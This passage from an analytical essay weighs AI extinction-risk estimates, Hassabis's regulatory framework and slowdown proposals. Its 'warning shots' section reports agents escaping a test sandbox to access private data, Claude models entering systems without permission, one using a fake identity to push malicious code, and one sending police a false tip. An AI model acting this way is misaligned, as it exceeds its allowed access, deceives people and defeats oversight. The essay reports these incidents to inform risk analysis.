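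In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and newspaper columnist Harford (2026) describes a similar project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose forecasters are AI systems. They predict disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Harford sees this range as an advantage because people can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

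People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in that field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their answers, the median was 25 percent and the range was 5 to 95 percent. The question didn't mention AI, and it covered futures in which everyone survives. One attendee put extinction itself below 10 percent.

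The summit's sample is also far from neutral, because few people devote their careers to a risk they consider remote. A critic added that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had encouraged them to read influential memos beforehand. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

A sample of ordinary AI researchers has the opposite problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether only worried people bother to learn them.

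Forecasting websites draw on a broader, though self-selected, group of people. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average. That figure covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

| Who answered | What they estimated, by 2100 | Estimate |
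|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38 percent (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3 percent (median) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years | 2 percent (median) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years | 10 percent (median) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 5 percent (mean) |
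| Existential risk summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25 percent (median) |

### The lack of past cases

Critics of these estimates think even a well-run survey only collects guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable theory, or the judgement of someone with a good track record. Astronomers combine the first two to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to work out how often larger ones should happen and how much damage they would do. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the people who govern it will behave.

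Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", doesn't think that averaging helps, because combining many baseless numbers just produces another one.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, replies that forecasters can still start from events that resemble AGI in some way. For example, people have often invented things that seemed to threaten humanity, and none has killed everyone. A standard statistical rule starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, and then adds the real cases:

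Chance of extinction = 0.5 / (number of threatening inventions + 1)

The estimate for the next such invention is 4.5 percent if you count 10 earlier ones and 0.6 percent if you count 80. Freitas-Groff's own versions ranged from 0.61 to 6.33 percent. Other comparisons gave very different answers. When a much more capable species appeared, an average of 6.7 percent of the other species died out, but the average for known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, was about 0.005 percent.

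Combining the comparisons in different ways gave estimates of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The result depends heavily on whether AGI is more like a new species or a new invention, so the method still requires judgement. But it shows what someone would have to believe to reach a very high or very low figure, and most of the comparisons don't support a chance above 50%.

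#### Why a good record is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether a very small probability is accurate. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1 percent. The event almost certainly won't happen, in which case the forecast will score 0.01², or 0.0001. An accurate forecast would score almost 0, so overestimating the risk by a factor of 10,000 barely changes the score.

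They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure of identifying the better one with the Brier score, or about 100 million with the logarithmic score, another common method. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

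This is a strong argument against trusting a figure such as 0.38 percent merely because superforecasters gave it. It doesn't show that the true risk is lower, since people with a good record on ordinary questions could also seriously underestimate an unprecedented event. A reader of the essay made a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments choose measures that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the measures shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

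### Whose authority is behind a number

People may also trust a number too much because of who gave it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) shares Shendruk's worry that the public treats a figure such as Hubinger's as an expert estimate.

They are right that such a number is weak evidence about AI, but it is much better evidence of what the speaker believes. Geoffrey Irving, a former DeepMind safety researcher, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes there is about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Readers can reject his figure and still know how likely he thinks that outcome is. If he had said "non-negligible", they might have thought he agreed with Hassabis.

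Verbal estimates also benefit from a speaker's reputation. Journalists report Hassabis's "non-zero" because he helped to build one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but neither he nor Irving has past cases of human extinction to learn from. His phrase does have one advantage over a number, which is that people won't put it into a formula and mistake the result for a scientific finding.

Harford has a different worry, that p(doom) is a poor way to start a conversation. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to inform a decision. Even an accurate forecast may leave out what matters. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, two people could agree on a 10 percent chance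 of AI catastrophe but want very different safeguards because one fears misuse and the other misalignment.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers started with the arguments instead. He explained that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. In January 2025, his main argument against the danger was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people. He later decided that most of his objections at the time were the ones that come to mind first, and that people who had studied the subject already had answers to them. He said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

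Gowers still found numbers useful for working out the implications of a belief he might come to hold. He asked whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he thought AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years and did little about it. He also calculated that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, but the risk must be at least 0.1 percent, so knowing only that it is "non-zero" would not be enough.

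### Whether the spread supports Hassabis

The range of published estimates gives Hassabis good reason not to choose a single number. Some of the spread comes from different questions and samples, but the participants in the 2022 tournament answered the same question and had months to persuade one another, and the two medians still differed by a factor of eight. Their records on nearer events don't show whom to believe. Hinton seems to agree with Hassabis about how little anyone knows. He recently told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but, as Harford reported, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

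The spread is a much weaker reason for giving no numbers at all. Suppose the government from the safeguard example takes the two tournament medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, as rival estimates of the risk. Both estimates justify a safeguard that is worth buying at any risk above 0.1 percent, and neither justifies one that is worth buying only above 10 percent. The disagreement affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the two medians, as it does for the $10 billion safeguard, and the government then knows that it needs better evidence before spending the money. If both groups had said only that the risk was "non-negligible", the government would not have known that they disagreed.

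## What the leaders say should be done about the risk

Hassabis has said much more about how people should respond to the risk than about how large it is. He has called his approach "cautious optimism" since July 2025, but the measures he proposes have become stronger. By September 2026 he was supporting a call to slow AI development.

### The case for "cautious optimism"

Right after declining to give a p(doom) on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said that "the only rational, sensible approach is to proceed with cautious optimism". He reasoned that nobody knows how AI will turn out and that the stakes are huge either way. AI might cure all diseases, end scarcity and take people to the stars, or it might lead to catastrophe.

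His optimism comes partly from his belief that humanity needs AI to deal with other threats, such as climate change. In 2025, his caution mainly meant calling for more research to define the risks more precisely and address them. He thought this probably needed "10 times more effort" than it was getting. He didn't say whether he meant money, researchers or computing power, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone had met the target.

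This is a good argument for the research, which would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small, but a weaker one for proceeding with development. Someone could accept everything Hassabis said about uncertainty and high stakes and still conclude that developers should wait, because most of the benefits would still be available in ten years, while extinction would be permanent.

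But waiting also does permanent harm. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, some people will die during any delay who would otherwise have lived. A long delay would also leave humanity to face its other problems without AI's help. The more that waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe, the less sense it makes to proceed. Hassabis didn't tell Fridman how much he expected waiting to reduce it.

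### AGI by about 2030

Hassabis does not think there is much time. In January 2026 he discussed AGI with Amodei at Davos, in a session that the World Economic Forum (2026) released as a podcast. The moderator reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50 percent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same timeline", according to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day.

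He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, partly because a computer can check the results. Checking a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment, which takes longer. He also thought AI still lacked some necessary abilities.

Hassabis is evidently willing to put a probability on the arrival of AGI, even though nobody has built one before. He presumably finds this easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe because he can watch AI systems improve from year to year, but has no comparable way to measure progress towards a catastrophe.

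He sounded more urgent as the year went on. In May he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. The singularity is a hypothetical point when technology starts changing too fast for people to predict or follow. In July he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

He also worried about competition between laboratories. In a talk that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he warned of a "race to the bottom", in which each laboratory takes less care because it fears falling behind. In 2011, Legg had already worried about an arms race. Hassabis wanted "smart regulation" that could change as quickly as the technology.

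A year earlier he had told Fridman that he hoped for a more ambitious solution, an international project modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The world's best researchers would carefully complete the final steps to AGI there before anyone deployed it. A single joint project would largely end the race, while regulation would let it continue but aim to make it safer. He admitted that such a project would be difficult in the political climate at the time, but he thought a new Manhattan Project, with states racing to turn AI into weapons, would be very dangerous.

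### The framework of July 2026

Hassabis set out his plan for regulation in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he announced that he was stepping down as chief executive. He again recommended cautious optimism, but he now said he was confident that people could deal with the technical risks properly "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he thought they were not doing so.

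He listed the risks roughly in the order he expected them. Advanced models already make cyberattacks easier, and nuclear and biological threats may soon follow. Later, people will need to keep control of systems that act independently and improve themselves, and to deal with problems nobody has thought of yet. The essay never mentions extinction and gives no probability for any of these dangers.

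His main proposal is a new American standards body for the most advanced models. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and most of its money would probably come from the AI industry.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all Frontier-class models, including foreign and downloadable ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

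The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. They would also look for deception and attempts to get round safety restrictions. Laboratories would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

The body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that this would happen if major risks came to light, but Hassabis was less specific and did not say who would decide, what evidence they would need or how long a slowdown might last.

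The plan's review before release would come soon enough to stop the public from misusing a model, but it could come too late for a system that improves itself. Such a system could become dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. The slowdown could help because it would cover development as well as release, but only if someone outside the laboratory learnt of the danger in time.

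Exempting models below the threshold may also be a problem. Hassabis told Axios' AI+ newsletter (2026) that within 18 months, today's hacking abilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models that no government can control. He also wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves. If it raised the threshold each time, a model that needed a review in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be no less useful to a terrorist. The body would need some fixed thresholds based on what a model can do, regardless of how capable the best models become.

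### Support for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He had come to believe that extra spending on safety would not be enough to prevent harm, because AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer that safety work needed time to catch up. He did not ask anyone to stop, and expected progress to "still seem fast".

Hassabis replied on X within about a day. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as writing that the "direction is correct", though the details needed refining. This goes further than his July essay, where he wrote that a future body might arrange a slowdown if necessary. But he endorsed a general direction and did not commit Google DeepMind to slowing down by any particular amount.

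In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the AI industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning that competition, and thought this mattered even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

Karpf's objection also applies to Hassabis's standards body, because the industry would fund it and help design its first tests. Government supervision and independent board members would help. But the laboratories know the most about their own models, so the body would depend on them for information until it had enough experts and computing power of its own.

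A plan led by the United States also needs the American government's support. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI.

### Warning shots

In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis discussed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Yicai's *Google chief scientist warns that AI agent attacks are "early warning signals"* (Liu, 2026) describes the main ones. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal security test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then got into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accessed a limited amount of private data.

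Anthropic reported that month that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. One model had invented an online identity to try to get people to approve malicious code. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website's spam filter blocked the tip.

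Hassabis called the hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He thought they had done little damage because the systems were not yet very powerful, but that such incidents could become major within the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure AI. He had used almost the same phrase about cyber risks in July.

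The incidents count against his view in 2024 that sandboxes and ordinary security would be good enough for intermediate systems. OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, and by his own account they were not very powerful. The incidents are not direct evidence about extinction, however. Most happened during tests, some of which were designed to find out how well the models could hack.

He told the Dublin audience that an international body would eventually have to set standards, and that its certification process should be "proportionate with the risks as we see it". That is hard to do if nobody will say how large the risks are. InternetUA's *Head of Google DeepMind warns of large-scale AI cyberattacks* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar controls.

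He also wanted AI companies to learn from how the nuclear industry protects its critical systems, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). One of the nuclear industry's main lessons is to estimate the probability of a disaster. Engineers work out how often each pump, valve and power supply is likely to fail, and combine the results into a probability that the reactor core will be damaged. American regulators use a benchmark of about one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. AI developers can't do the same calculation yet, because they don't know all the ways a model can fail or how often each one happens.

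### Should a developer who fears catastrophe stop?

No regulator would let a company start a reactor near a city if the company could say only that the chance of a meltdown was "probably non-negligible". The company would have to show that the reactor was safe enough, rather than leaving residents to prove that it was dangerous. Critics can reasonably ask why a developer of AGI should face a lower standard when the risk extends to everyone on Earth and almost no one has agreed to take it.

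On this view, the lack of a number strengthens the case for stopping, because a developer who can't estimate the risk can't show that it is below any acceptable limit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar charge when he left the industry in September 2026. According to The Times of Israel, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving models. He was not talking about Google DeepMind, but it is also trying to build AGI.

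The usual reply is that one laboratory can't remove the risk by stopping. Its rivals would carry on, its researchers could join them, and AGI might arrive only slightly later. If the laboratory had been more careful than the others, its stopping might even increase the danger. It would also lose much of its influence over safety standards. A reactor is different, because a company's decision not to build one doesn't cause another to be built in the same place.

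In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading laboratories also wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Stephanie Chan, who signed it, counted Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

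This is a strong reply, but it holds only if the laboratory's work makes little difference to its rivals, which is not always true. For example, Google's Brain team invented the Transformer, which Google's rivals then used to build their own language models. A laboratory that makes discoveries like that speeds up everyone else, so if it stopped, the world would gain more time than its market share suggests.

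Every laboratory can also claim to be more careful than the ones that would replace it, and they can't all be right. The reply is therefore most convincing from a developer that can show it has a better safety record. By the same reasoning, the risk would fall much more if all developers slowed down together, so each has a strong reason to seek an agreement.

### When waiting is worthwhile

A simple model shows what someone would need to know before choosing to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if:

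Fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit forgone

All the values here are illustrative. Let one unit be the benefit that advanced AI would bring the world in a year, and suppose that a catastrophe would cost 200 units. A delay of one year costs 1 unit, so waiting is worthwhile if:

Fall × 200 > 1

Fall > 1 / 200 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

Whether developers should wait depends on how much a delay would lower the risk. A year's delay that lowered it from 10 to 9 percent would prevent an expected loss of 2 units but cause a loss of 1, so they should wait. A year's delay that lowered it from 40 to 39.8 percent would prevent an expected loss of only 0.4 units and still cause a loss of 1, so they should proceed, even though the risk is four times as high.

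The size of the risk still matters, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. For each of these figures, the table shows what share of the risk a year's delay would have to remove if that figure were the overall chance of catastrophe.

| Whose figure | Risk without waiting | Share of the risk that waiting must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38 percent | Even all of it is not enough |
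| AI experts, 2022 | 3 percent | More than a sixth |
| Legg's lower figure | 5 percent | More than a tenth |
| Legg's higher figure | 50 percent | More than a hundredth |

Waiting is easy to justify if the risk is 50 percent, but not if it is 0.38 percent. Hassabis's "non-negligible" could describe any of the four risks. Even someone who knew the exact risk would have to estimate what a delay would achieve, and none of Legg, Hassabis, Ibrahim or the 2025 safety paper gives a figure for that. Hassabis comes closest when he writes that people can deal with the risks only if they have enough time, which implies that waiting would help but doesn't indicate how much.

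The answer also depends on what people value. Someone who cares about all the generations that would never be born might put the loss at 20,000 units, and then a fall in risk of just 0.005 percentage points is enough to justify a year's delay. Hassabis's point about other threats raises the required fall. If those threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and AGI would remove that danger, a year's delay means losing an extra 0.2 units, and the fall has to exceed 0.6 percentage points.

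Developers can also use the model to estimate how long to wait. If the first year of delay lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, the second by 0.7 and the third by 0.3, they should wait two years, because a third year would prevent a loss of only 0.6 units while causing a loss of 1.

These falls in risk would depend on how people used the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice. A year of intensive safety research might lower the risk a great deal, but if companies only stockpiled chips during that year, the risk might rise because AI could improve in one sudden jump when development resumed.

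### If rivals do not wait

Suppose that the risk is 10 percent and would fall to 8 percent if every leading laboratory waited a year. The delay would prevent a loss of 4 units and cause a loss of 1. If only one laboratory waited, the risk might fall only to 9.9 percent. That delay would prevent a loss of 0.2 units and still cause a loss of 1, so it would not be worthwhile.

However, the world would also lose much less, because the other laboratories would still provide most of the benefits of AI. If the world lost only 0.1 units, stopping alone would be slightly worthwhile after all. The laboratory might lose most of its business, but the model doesn't include that loss. So the argument that one laboratory makes little difference doesn't show that it should carry on. The case for carrying on requires that leaving would make things worse, for example by letting less careful rivals take the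 lead.

| Who waits | Change in the risk | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading laboratories | Falls by 2 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One, and the race slows slightly | Falls by 0.1 points | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One, and less careful rivals take the lead | Rises by 0.3 points | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

An agreement that left out some countries would fall somewhere in between. If only American laboratories waited and the risk fell by 0.4 points, the delay would avoid a loss of 0.8 units, so it would be worthwhile only if waiting caused a smaller loss. Hassabis told Fridman that dealing with bad actors might require China and the United States to agree on at least some basic standards. The same is probably true of a slowdown.

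A laboratory might also stop to persuade others to join it. Suppose that no general agreement would happen otherwise, and that less careful rivals would take the lead if the attempt failed. Stopping would then gain 3 units if it worked and lose 0.7 if it didn't, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 0.7 / 3.7, or about 19 percent. A safer option would be to promise publicly to slow down if certain rivals did the same and outsiders could check that everyone complied. Hassabis's July essay contains no such promise, although a slowdown coordinated by his standards body would work in much the same way.
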